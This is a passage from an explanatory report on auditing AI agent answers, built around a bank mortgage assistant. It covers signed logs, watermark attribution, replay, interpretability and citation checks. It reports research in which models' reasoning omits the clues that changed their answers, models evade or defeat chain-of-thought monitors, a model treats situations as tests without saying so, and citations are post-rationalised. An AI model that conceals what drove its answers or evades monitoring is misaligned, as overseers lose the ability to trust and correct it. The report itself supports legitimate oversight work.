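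| 2, hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | Someone recalculates the whole chain |
| 3, signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the original system | The holder of the key signs a rewritten log |

A log at a higher level can lack a protection that a lower level provides. A signed chain on an ordinary disk reaches level 3, although someone could delete its last entries, which level 1 rules out. The scale also has no level for fingerprints held by an outside party, so an auditor who hears that a log is at level 3 should still ask who holds the key and where the latest fingerprint is. Few systems reach even level 3. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

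Their evidence that such logging is practical comes from Aegis, their software for intercepting tool calls. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) explain that a component in the agent's software sends each call to a gateway. The gateway scans the call for signs of an attack, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human approval. Aegis adds a signed record of the decision to a hash chain, which puts Aegis at level 3.

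The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95 per cent of calls and 23.1 for 99 per cent. These figures cover reading the call's contents, the trip to the gateway and back, and the checks. Signing and storing the record are not listed among the components, so the figures do not quite measure the delay that a tamper-evident log adds. Other measurements suggest that signing and storing add little. Adding an entry to the hash chain in *Governed MCP* takes 0.73 millionths of a second. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, all the checks for a request with one tool call take about 174 millionths of a second, most of it spent verifying signatures.

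In the tests, Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent that applies to the firewall, not the log. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. If the mortgage assistant made three tool calls per answer and gave a million answers a day, the same rate would mean 36,000 wrongly flagged calls daily. The bank's real rate would depend on how its software phrases queries, and an engineer could exempt particular tools.

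The evaluation covers blocked attacks, delay and false alarms, but not attempts to alter or truncate the log. The delay test made calls one after another, so it provides little evidence about delay when thousands of agents write at once. Aegis also misses any call that bypasses its component, such as one the agent's code sends directly to the account system. A bank could prevent such direct calls by giving the account system's password only to the gateway. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own tools throughout and have not demonstrated a complete audit of any deployed system.

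Another gap is that the Aegis gateway receives a model's response only when it contains a tool call. In the mortgage example, the gateway would record the policy search and both balance look-ups, but not the answer "You may repay £20,000 this year", because it is plain text. The bank would have to add the answer to the log separately.

### When only the text survives

Nian and colleagues note in their summary of Aegis that it has no built-in way to recover anything if its logs are missing. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, called implicit execution tracing, for systems in which several agents contribute to one document. Suppose the bank used one agent to explain policy, another to report balances and a third to give affordability advice, and a loan officer pasted their combined output into an email without the agents' names. The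 method would try to work out which agent wrote each passage.

The method uses the randomness in how an agent picks each word-piece. Each agent has a secret key that makes some word-pieces slightly more likely and others slightly less. The favoured word-pieces depend on the preceding one, so the text doesn't visibly repeat particular words. On 100 arithmetic and 100 school mathematics problems, the added signals made no significant difference to how many the agents solved.

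An auditor needs a register of every agent's key. For each word-piece j and agent a, the software calculates a score xⱼ(a), which is higher if that agent's key favoured the word-piece. It then averages the scores over a window of w word-pieces starting at position t:

f(t, a) = [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)] / w

The average should be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. A boundary goes where the leading agent's margin over the others changes sharply.

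A longer window makes it easier to tell agents apart. As a simplified example, suppose a key favours half of all word-pieces, and the agent using it chooses a favoured one 60 per cent of the time. In a window of 64 word-pieces, the width used in the main experiments, an auditor would expect about 38 favoured ones from that agent and 32 from any other. In a ten-piece sentence, the expected counts are six and five, which are too close to tell apart, so the method would be poorly suited to the one-line mortgage answer.

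The experiments measured two different things, which the table keeps apart.

| Task | Without the signals | With the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Say which agent wrote each word-piece | 0.729 to 0.766 | 0.818 to 0.867 |
| Name the agent at fault, intact transcript | 35.20 to 54.33% | 33.13 to 54.16% |
| Name the agent at fault, identifiers removed | 0 to 4.17% | 21.51 to 24.45% |

The first row comes from conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in three patterns. These tests withheld agent names from the auditing software, so 0.818 to 0.867 is the accuracy without identifiers. The comparison figures are for the best method that relied on wording alone. Two older schemes for marking text scored 0.744 to 0.842, so part of the improvement comes from having any signal at all. General-purpose language models asked to divide up the text scored below 0.33.

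The other two rows use a separate collection of failed agent runs, for which people had identified the agent responsible. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each transcript and tried to name that agent. *Auditable Agents* reports the 21.51 to 24.45 per cent soon after the first result, but it is the success rate at this much harder task, not a lower score on the same measure. The model often failed at the task even with every name in place. The comparison with 0 to 4.17 per cent favours the method, since a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript names nobody. Even with the signals, an investigator who relied on the model's answers would blame the wrong agent, or none, in more than three cases out of four.

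The signals survive some editing. In one set-up, where the software already knew the true boundaries, shortening the text or translating it into French and back lowered word-piece accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five. Heavier rewriting weakens the signals further. The method also assumes honest agents, and nobody has tested it against someone who deliberately removes or forges the signals. It works only if the bank installed it before producing the text. If the bank rents its model, the provider would probably have to add the signals, because they alter the probabilities at every word-piece.

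*TRACE* (2026) notes that signals in text are largely lost when an agent's decisions become structured records, such as a tool's name and arguments. Often only one tool makes sense, and pushing the agent towards another would harm its work. *TRACE* instead places its signal in the agent's pattern of actions, but an auditor can read it only if a log of those actions survives.

Even perfect attribution would show only which agent wrote the text, not whether it was accurate. The signal depends on the agent's key and the preceding word-piece, so the policy agent would leave the same kind of mark whether it wrote "ten per cent" or "five per cent". The bank could use the marks to decide to start with the policy agent, but not to find out which version of the policy that agent had read or whether another agent had supplied the figure. If a final agent rewrote all the contributions into one reply,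 as a customer-facing assistant well might, every sentence would carry that agent's mark.

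## Can the model's explanation or a second run replace a record?

A loan officer who has only an email promising £20,000, but no trace, can still ask the assistant how it arrived at the figure. The officer can also ask it the customer's question again and compare the answers. Both checks take a few seconds and produce some evidence, but neither recovers what a trace would have recorded, such as which version of the policy the assistant used or how old the balance was.

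### Explanations after the answer, reasoning before it

An explanation requested afterwards comes from a new run. The software adds the officer's question to the end of the old conversation, and the model continues that text as it would any other. It will probably write that it checked the bank's policy and took ten per cent of the balance, because a competent assistant would have done that. This answer is likely whether the search returned the current policy, an old one or nothing. If the officer opens a new conversation and pastes in only the email, the model receives no information about the original run.

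An operator can test whether such explanations are reliable by changing the figure in the old conversation to £30,000 and asking the same question. If the model justifies the altered figure as fluently as the real one, its justifications are not evidence of how it produced the real one.

Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, is better evidence because it can affect the answer. If the reasoning contains "the limit is ten per cent", the final figure can depend on those words, though the model might have reached it without them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports tests of nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The researchers estimated from each model's internal state when it had settled on an answer, and compared this with the point where the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, most commonly because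 the model kept writing reasoning after it had settled.

Many specialists nevertheless treat the reasoning as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers (38 per cent) did so, compared with an average of 25 per cent across all the fields it surveyed.

### Planting a clue and looking for it in the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning reports what determined an answer, researchers need a case where they know the cause. They create one by planting it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a clue that points to a particular wrong option. If the answer moves to that option, they conclude that the clue moved it, and check whether the reasoning mentions the clue. The result is a simple ratio:

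faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the clue / all influenced answers

In the mortgage case, the clue might be a customer's remark that a friend was allowed to repay £30,000. If the assistant then answers £30,000 but cites only the bank's policy in its reasoning, the reasoning is unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of clue on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the clues that had influenced its answers in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per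 cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

These models still did better than those without such training. Chua and Evans (2025) used a different set of cues in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

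Young extended the method to 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions from two widely used collections. The clues changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the clue in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied a good deal with the type of clue.

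| Clue | What the question contained | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A statement that the model had chosen this option before | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor's endorsement of the option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags presenting the option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading system | A statement that the automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Leaked key | A statement that the option came from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% |

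The first two clues most resemble what a bank's customers write, such as "You told me £30,000 last week" or "my accountant says it's £30,000." These clues are also among the types acknowledged least often in the models' reasoning.

The percentages are uncertain because a second language model usually decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the clue. When Young replaced the main judge with a combination of keyword matching and three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with the main judge, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit clues, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which applies a similar test to the medical explanations of proprietary models, treats its keyword counts as lower bounds because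 keyword matching may miss subtle acknowledgements. Young also ran each question only once without a clue and once with each clue, so some answers may have changed by chance.

The pattern persists in newer models. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. All of them followed simple clues without disclosing it, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

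*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids planted clues, which could be criticised as artificial, and looks for contradictions instead. An equivalent test at the bank would ask whether a customer's allowance is more than £15,000, and in a separate run whether £15,000 is more than her allowance. If the model answers yes to both, with a different line of reasoning each time, at least one of its arguments did not determine its answer. The study found such cases on standard questions, even in models trained to reason, though less often.

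### What the operator is allowed to read

Most of this research uses models whose reasoning is open to inspection. A bank that rents a recent model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can obtain at most a summary of its reasoning, and only the provider can compare that summary with the full text. If the customer's remark about her friend influenced the answer, the reasoning may omit it, or the summary may leave it out even though the reasoning includes it.

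In Young's rough keyword count, the models mentioned the clue in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers, so a bank that logs only answers would miss most of these mentions. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the shares were 93 per cent and zero. The evidence does not establish Young's interpretation of the gap as systematic suppression, because the prompt asked the models only to select one option, and a short answer naturally omits how the model chose it.

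A bank that hosts an open-weight model itself can store every word of the reasoning, but it would have to weigh this benefit against any accuracy lost by giving up the strongest proprietary models.

### Why the reasoning may still be worth reading

Several researchers think the clue experiments have made people too pessimistic. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any account in ordinary language must compress a calculation spread across the whole model, so a missing clue may mean the explanation is incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters less to an auditor than to a theorist, because if the assistant's reasoning correctly cites the policy but omits the remark that changed the answer, the auditor will still look for the fault in the wrong place.

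*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that a model's reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor the model. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad. A model doing a long calculation has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and if it writes them down, a reader can check them.

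Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. Dhoot's replication supports this. When models had to work out the clue before they could use it, they chose the option it indicated barely more often than they would have by chance. Young also describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

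A current model can work out ten per cent of £200,000, as the mortgage question requires, without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have played no part in the answer. Working out whether a couple with two irregular incomes can afford a loan over 25 years takes more steps, so the written steps are more likely to affect the answer.

Even then, the reasoning can omit something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patients' records. In cases where one of the models had less than a one per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of its correct answers, and a clinical entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at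 least 24 per cent. The model's reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether these details affected the final answer directly, after the reasoning was complete. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, then added the detail only for the final answer. This reproduced only about 7 per cent of the effect of the patient's sex and 14 per cent of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, by shifting steps that appeared to be about something else. The models had at most 31 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

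The two sets of results are compatible, because the model had to work through Dhoot's difficult clues but could use a patient's sex without any working. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning will reliably reveal a factor only if the model must devote many consecutive steps to it. A customer's remark that "my friend repaid £30,000" needs no working out, so it could influence even a long affordability calculation without being mentioned in the reasoning.

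Reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments with school mathematics in which models gave correct answers after writing incorrect derivations. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) regards a correct answer with an error in its reasoning as the case that matters most. An auditor cannot detect such an error from the answer alone. An auditor at the bank can use the reasoning as a list of things to check. If it mentions a ten per cent limit from document MP-07, the auditor can look up that document, which is quicker than searching the whole policy archive. The auditor then relies on the document as evidence rather than on the reasoning.

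### Why the same question can get a different answer

Running the question again avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but the second answer can differ from the first even if the bank has changed nothing. The assistant runs at a temperature of 0.2, so it chooses some tokens (words or parts of words) by chance. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should in theory always get the same answer, but in practice the answers can still differ.

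The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A computer stores each number in a model with a limited set of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

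A model's calculation contains a vast number of such sums. To use its chips efficiently, a provider processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. The software divides long sums among the chip's processing cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. The same mortgage question therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic at a busy hour than at midnight. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two word-pieces are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues its answer from different text.

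A second run can differ from the first because the server is also handling requests from other customers, which vary unpredictably. Engineers often attribute the difference to the chip's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip with the same data and got identical results every time.

The company then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word-pieces. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

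The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach. A bank that hosts its own model can use it, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to switch it on.

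Fixing the order of addition does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the chips can alter answers, as can the batch size. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. In an agent, one different word-piece early on can also change a search query. The search may then return a different document, and the rest of the run will rest on different evidence.

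### What a faithful replay needs

To repeat the run of 12 May exactly, an engineer must keep all of the following constant.

| What to freeze | Reason | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of each model call, including instructions and the compacted conversation | A lost or edited sentence changes the question | The bank |
| Results of each search and tool call, including failures | The index and the balance have changed since | The bank |
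| Model weights and numerical precision | A new version, or cruder rounding, gives other probabilities | The provider |
| Temperature, cut-offs and random draws | At 0.2, chance picks some of the word-pieces | The bank sets some; the provider holds the draws |
| Serving software, batch size, type and number of chips | They determine the order of addition | The provider |
| Routing and safety filters | They can change or block what the customer receives | The provider |

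The first two rows are the core of the trace. A bank without a record cannot carry out a faithful replay, so a replay cannot replace the record. With the first two rows and no help from the provider, the bank can run a more limited replay by giving the stored text to whatever model it can still reach and supplying the stored tool results instead of querying the live systems. Investigators can also use such replays to look for the step where a run went wrong.

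Cryptography may eventually settle one row of the table, the identity of the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method by which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced a given response. Customers currently cannot check this, and a routing service could substitute a cheaper model unnoticed. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, far too much for a million mortgage answers a day. Such a proof also would not show whether the policy in the prompt was current.

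### What agreement between runs shows

If the officer repeats the question 20 times and gets £20,000 every time, this shows that the assistant, as it stands today, gives that answer fairly consistently. But 20 runs establish even this only loosely. If the runs are independent, an assistant that gives some other answer 14 per cent of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of answering £20,000 in all 20.

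If the index still holds the old policy, all 20 runs will read it and be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that £20,000 is correct. Making the software deterministic weakens the evidence further, because the system can then produce only one output, and 1,000 copies of it carry no more information than the first.

Reruns also cannot show that the assistant never gave a different answer. Suppose the customer has an email that quotes £30,000, and the bank's 20 reruns all give £20,000. The reruns don't establish that somebody mistyped the figure. In the Feynman experiment, eight answers in 1,000 took the rarer wording, so an investigator who repeated that prompt 20 times would have had about an 85 per cent chance of never seeing it. The bank may also have corrected its index or changed its prompt template since May, in which case the reruns test a different system from the one the customer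 used.

Disagreement among the runs is often more useful. If six of the 20 runs give a different figure from the same stored text, the original answer depended partly on chance, and other customers in the same position have probably been given different figures. The officer still needs the policy and the balance to know which figure is right.

### Taking a passage away

A more targeted experiment removes one passage from the stored prompt and checks whether the answer changes. Bürger and colleagues supply the arithmetic, which they share with epidemiologists who estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure accounts for. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give a particular answer with the passage present, and p₀ the share without it. The minimum share of those answers that the passage influenced is

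R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

or zero if the passage makes the answer less likely. Suppose the assistant says £20,000 in 950 of 1,000 runs when the prompt contains the bank's policy, and in 190 of 1,000 when an engineer deletes it. R is then (0.95 − 0.19) / 0.95, or 80 per cent. In the remaining runs, the ten per cent limit may have come from old customer transcripts in the model's training data.

The bank learns more from this about the assistant than about the complaint. The customer's answer could be among the 80 per cent or among the rest, and Bürger and colleagues state that such experiments alone cannot show which. The doubt shrinks as p₀ approaches zero. If the engineer deletes the balance of £200,000 instead, the model can hardly ever produce £20,000, so the bank can be almost sure that the balance contributed to this customer's answer. The bank can be less sure that the policy contributed,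 because the model could have learned the same rule elsewhere.

The experiment can also mislead when two retrieved documents both state the ten per cent limit, because removing either one may change nothing even though the model used them. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's answers, so Bürger and colleagues counted an effect only if it exceeded eight percentage points and appeared in more than five separate cases. An engineer who deletes a passage from one prompt and sees a new figure should repeat the test on other customers' questions before concluding that the passage caused the change. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* reports the reverse test, in which models were given only the passages they had named as sources.

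### Matching the answer to training text

If the rule did come from training, an investigator might look for it in the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, searches a model's training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data is public. A bank that rents a proprietary model cannot search the provider's data this way, but it can search the customer-service transcripts it used to train the model further.

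Finding "ten per cent of the outstanding balance each year" in 400 old transcripts would show that the model had encountered the old rule many times, but not that the transcripts produced this answer, since the retrieved policy contained the same words. A failed search proves even less, because a model can learn a rule from sentences it never repeats verbatim. A match is stronger evidence for a long, unusual sentence than for a common phrase or a round number.

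### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The field originally aimed to break a model into understandable components and describe how they work together. If researchers had achieved this, an auditor could in principle trace the ten per cent from the policy passage to the answer.

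Two leading interpretability teams have since prioritised more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. One of Lindsey's reasons is Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which affects whether operators can rely on written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, more questions will need no written steps, like the ten per cent sum.

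Anthropic's team now concentrates on tools that can help investigate particular incidents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in writing and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. Closer reconstructions earned higher rewards. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one, and other methods supported the finding.

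The reward does not directly require a description to be faithful or even readable, so a plausible description can be wrong. Lindsey writes that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Researchers can also find information inside a model without learning much about its answers, and a monitor can detect changes in answers when researchers can't find the mechanism behind them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. On questions about software vulnerabilities, they found internal representations that influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than one that always guessed the most common result. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis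 failed to isolate a compact mechanism responsible for the changes. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report evidence for faithfulness and monitorability separately.

Most operators would face the problem of access before any of these difficulties. Inspecting activations requires the model's weights, and a bank that rents its model does not have them. The bank would have to ask the provider to do the analysis, and the provider would first need the exact text that the model received on 12 May.

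## How can an answer be checked without knowing how it was made?

A loan officer who has only the email can still check the £20,000 against the bank's records for that day, as they would check a figure that a colleague had worked out by hand. Outside researchers have audited chatbots in the same way, without access to the systems behind them.

### Five claims in one answer

Suppose the assistant's full reply on 12 May was: "Your balance is £200,000. You may repay ten per cent of it each year without a charge, which is £20,000. Your allowance renews on 1 January. You can make the payment in our app." The officer first splits this into claims that can each be true or false separately, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "which is £20,000" becomes "this customer may repay £20,000 this year without a charge".

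The officer then decides which record is authoritative for each claim. It is best to decide this before looking anything up, because otherwise the officer may stop at the first document that matches the answer. Finally, the officer finds the evidence and marks each claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

| Claim | Authority | Evidence for 12 May | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance is £200,000 | Account ledger | £200,000 | Supported |
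| The yearly limit is ten per cent | Policy in force that day | Version 4: five per cent | Contradicted |
| She may repay £20,000 this year | Policy, ledger and arithmetic | £10,000 | Contradicted |
| The allowance renews on 1 January | Policy in force that day | "Each year", with no starting date | Undecidable |
| She can pay in the app | Product guide | The app accepts repayments | Supported |

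Whether an answer is judged correct can depend on which authority it is checked against. If the customer's mortgage contract guarantees her ten per cent for the whole fixed term, the contract overrides the policy and £20,000 is right. The table assumes that her contract refers to whatever policy is in force.

The renewal date cannot be determined because the policy does not specify whether the year starts on 1 January or on the anniversary of the loan. The officer should not mark the claim as supported just because 1 January is plausible. The product team could settle the point for future customers, but a decision made in June would not establish what the rule was in May.

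Two of the five claims are supported, but this count does not show how much harm the answer could do. If the bank charges three per cent on anything above the limit, a customer who repays £20,000 will pay £300 on the excess £10,000. If the app did not accept repayments, she would lose a few minutes. The direction of an error matters too, since a wrong answer of £5,000 would cost her only the interest she could have saved by repaying more. The officer should also treat the two contradicted claims as one mistake, since the £20,000 follows from the ten per cent.

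### What the answer left out, and when it was right

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the limit were still ten per cent, but the customer had already repaid £5,000 this year. If the agent told her only that she may repay ten per cent of her balance each year, it would be correct, but she might repay £5,000 too much.

Before reading the reply, the officer needs to list what an answer to the question must contain, because checking the reply's claims will not reveal what it leaves out. For the mortgage question, the list might include the limit, the amount already used, the charge for exceeding the limit and the renewal date. The assistant's reply of 12 May omits the amount used and the charge. Drawing up the list takes judgement, because a long list makes every short answer incomplete. One workable rule is to include only points that could change what the customer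 does.

Dates cause a different kind of error. In the mortgage example, £20,000 was right on 30 April and wrong on 1 May, when the new policy took effect. An officer who investigates in December must judge the answer by the policy in force when it was given. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, took this approach in its study of AI answers to news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Each answer carried the date when the assistant produced it, and journalists had to judge it by the facts as of that date.

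The facts can also change between the answer and the customer's decision. If the assistant had told her on 30 April that the limit was £20,000, and she had repaid that sum on 3 May after the limit fell, the answer would count as accurate but she would still owe a charge. If the bank already knew that the limit was about to fall, its fault would be failing to tell her.

### Automating the check

*FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) turned claim-by-claim checking into a score that software can calculate. The software breaks an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares each with a chosen source. For an answer y, the score is

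f(y) = facts in y that the source supports / all facts in y

The mortgage reply scores 2/5, or 40 per cent, with the undecidable claim counted as unsupported. A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers.

*FActScore* acknowledges that this measures precision and ignores omissions. An assistant that replied only "You can make the payment in our app" would score 100 per cent. An assistant that declines difficult questions may also score higher than one that attempts them, because the average excludes refusals.

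*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind the score, and none fits the mortgage case well. One is that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, but two officers could reasonably disagree about when "each year" begins. Another is that the source contains no conflicting information, but a bank's archive holds both version 3 and version 4 of the same policy. The third is that every fact carries equal weight. If the assistant added five true sentences about branch opening hours, its score would rise from 40 to 70 per cent, even though the customer would still pay the £300.

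SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, checks each fact against web search results instead of a fixed source. This suits general-knowledge questions. For the mortgage question, a web search might return a competitor's limit or an old copy of the bank's leaflet, so the bank would do better to use its policy register.

Both methods rely on a language model to make the judgements, and that model can make mistakes too. An operator can reduce this risk by having ordinary software check the balance and the arithmetic, and using the model only for claims that depend on interpreting a text.

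### Three tests of a citation

Many assistants cite sources, which an auditor can use as a starting point. If the mortgage reply cites document MP-07, for example, the auditor can ask whether the document exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the assistant relied on it.

The easiest check is whether a cited source exists. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that models without a search function, such as early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. Assistants that search are less likely to invent a document, but they can attach the wrong link. In one example from the EBU study, Google's Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

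To test support, the auditor reads the cited passage and checks whether it states or clearly implies the claim. The auditor should also look for important claims that have no citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel lies in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title) but none for "three months". Software that averages over the citations present can give such an answer a high mark even though nothing supports the stated length of the coma.

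A claim can pass the support test and still be false, like the ten per cent limit from the outdated policy. The same problem affects chatbots that search the web. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had produced for addresses across the United States. They found frequent errors, often because a chatbot had cited a website that was itself wrong and appeared to be partly AI-generated. An auditor who checked only whether the citations supported the claims would have missed many of these errors.

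Conversely, a claim can be true while its cited source is irrelevant. For a single answer, the auditor can handle both cases by recording groundedness and truth separately, with evidence for each.

### Did the assistant use the source it cited?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to produce it. A model may instead generate an answer from its training and then search for a document that seems to match, which they call post-rationalisation.

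They tested for it with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built to answer questions from documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. The researchers then added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage, where it gave no useful information, and asked the question again. A model that had read its sources properly should have ignored the altered passage.

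The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the researchers had chosen the passage at random. The rate was 57 per cent when the model had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when it had cited the passage for something else. These figures cover only the runs in which the model repeated its original phrase, which made up between 63 and 70 per cent of the total.

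Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57 per cent of citations lacked faithfulness, but this figure is the rate at which the model accepted passages altered to mislead it. The rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. They tested only one model, now two years old, and they acknowledge assuming that adding a passage does not itself change how the model works. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained to cite its sources may sometimes do little more than match words.

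Another of their conditions is that the answer should change if the cited document does, unless the model finds its evidence elsewhere. A bank can test this by editing a passage in the stored prompt instead of deleting it. The engineer changes "ten per cent" to "eight per cent" and runs the question again. If the assistant now answers £16,000, it used the passage in that run. If it still answers £20,000 and cites MP-07, the figure came from somewhere else.

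Some products write the answer first and then search separately for documents to cite, so the citations cannot reflect how the answer arose. An operator can ask its supplier whether the product works this way, and if it does, the product would fail without any experiment.

An auditor who only wants to know whether £20,000 was correct can ignore the reliance test and check the figure against any reliable document, even one the model never used. But if the assistant takes the limit from old transcripts in its training data and merely cites MP-07, updating the policy document will not correct its future answers, so reliance matters to anyone trying to fix them.

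### NIST's probes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing software that checks citations while an agent works. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes an open-source research agent that takes a question and a collection of trusted documents, assesses every section for relevance, and writes a report with citations. Probes, which are language models given strict marking criteria, then examine each citation and return a verdict with reasons. The software stores these verdicts alongside the report in a machine-readable audit trail.

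The demonstration includes three probes, which the table applies to invented statements about the bank's policy. Each statement cites a passage allowing ten per cent a year on fixed-rate mortgages unless the customer sells the house.

| Probe | What it looks for | Statement that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A claim that the source does not support or that it contradicts | "You may repay twenty per cent a year" |
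| Completeness | Selective use of the source, or more certainty than it expresses | "You may repay ten per cent a year whatever your plans" |
| Sufficiency | A broad claim based on narrow evidence | "All our mortgages allow ten per cent a year" |

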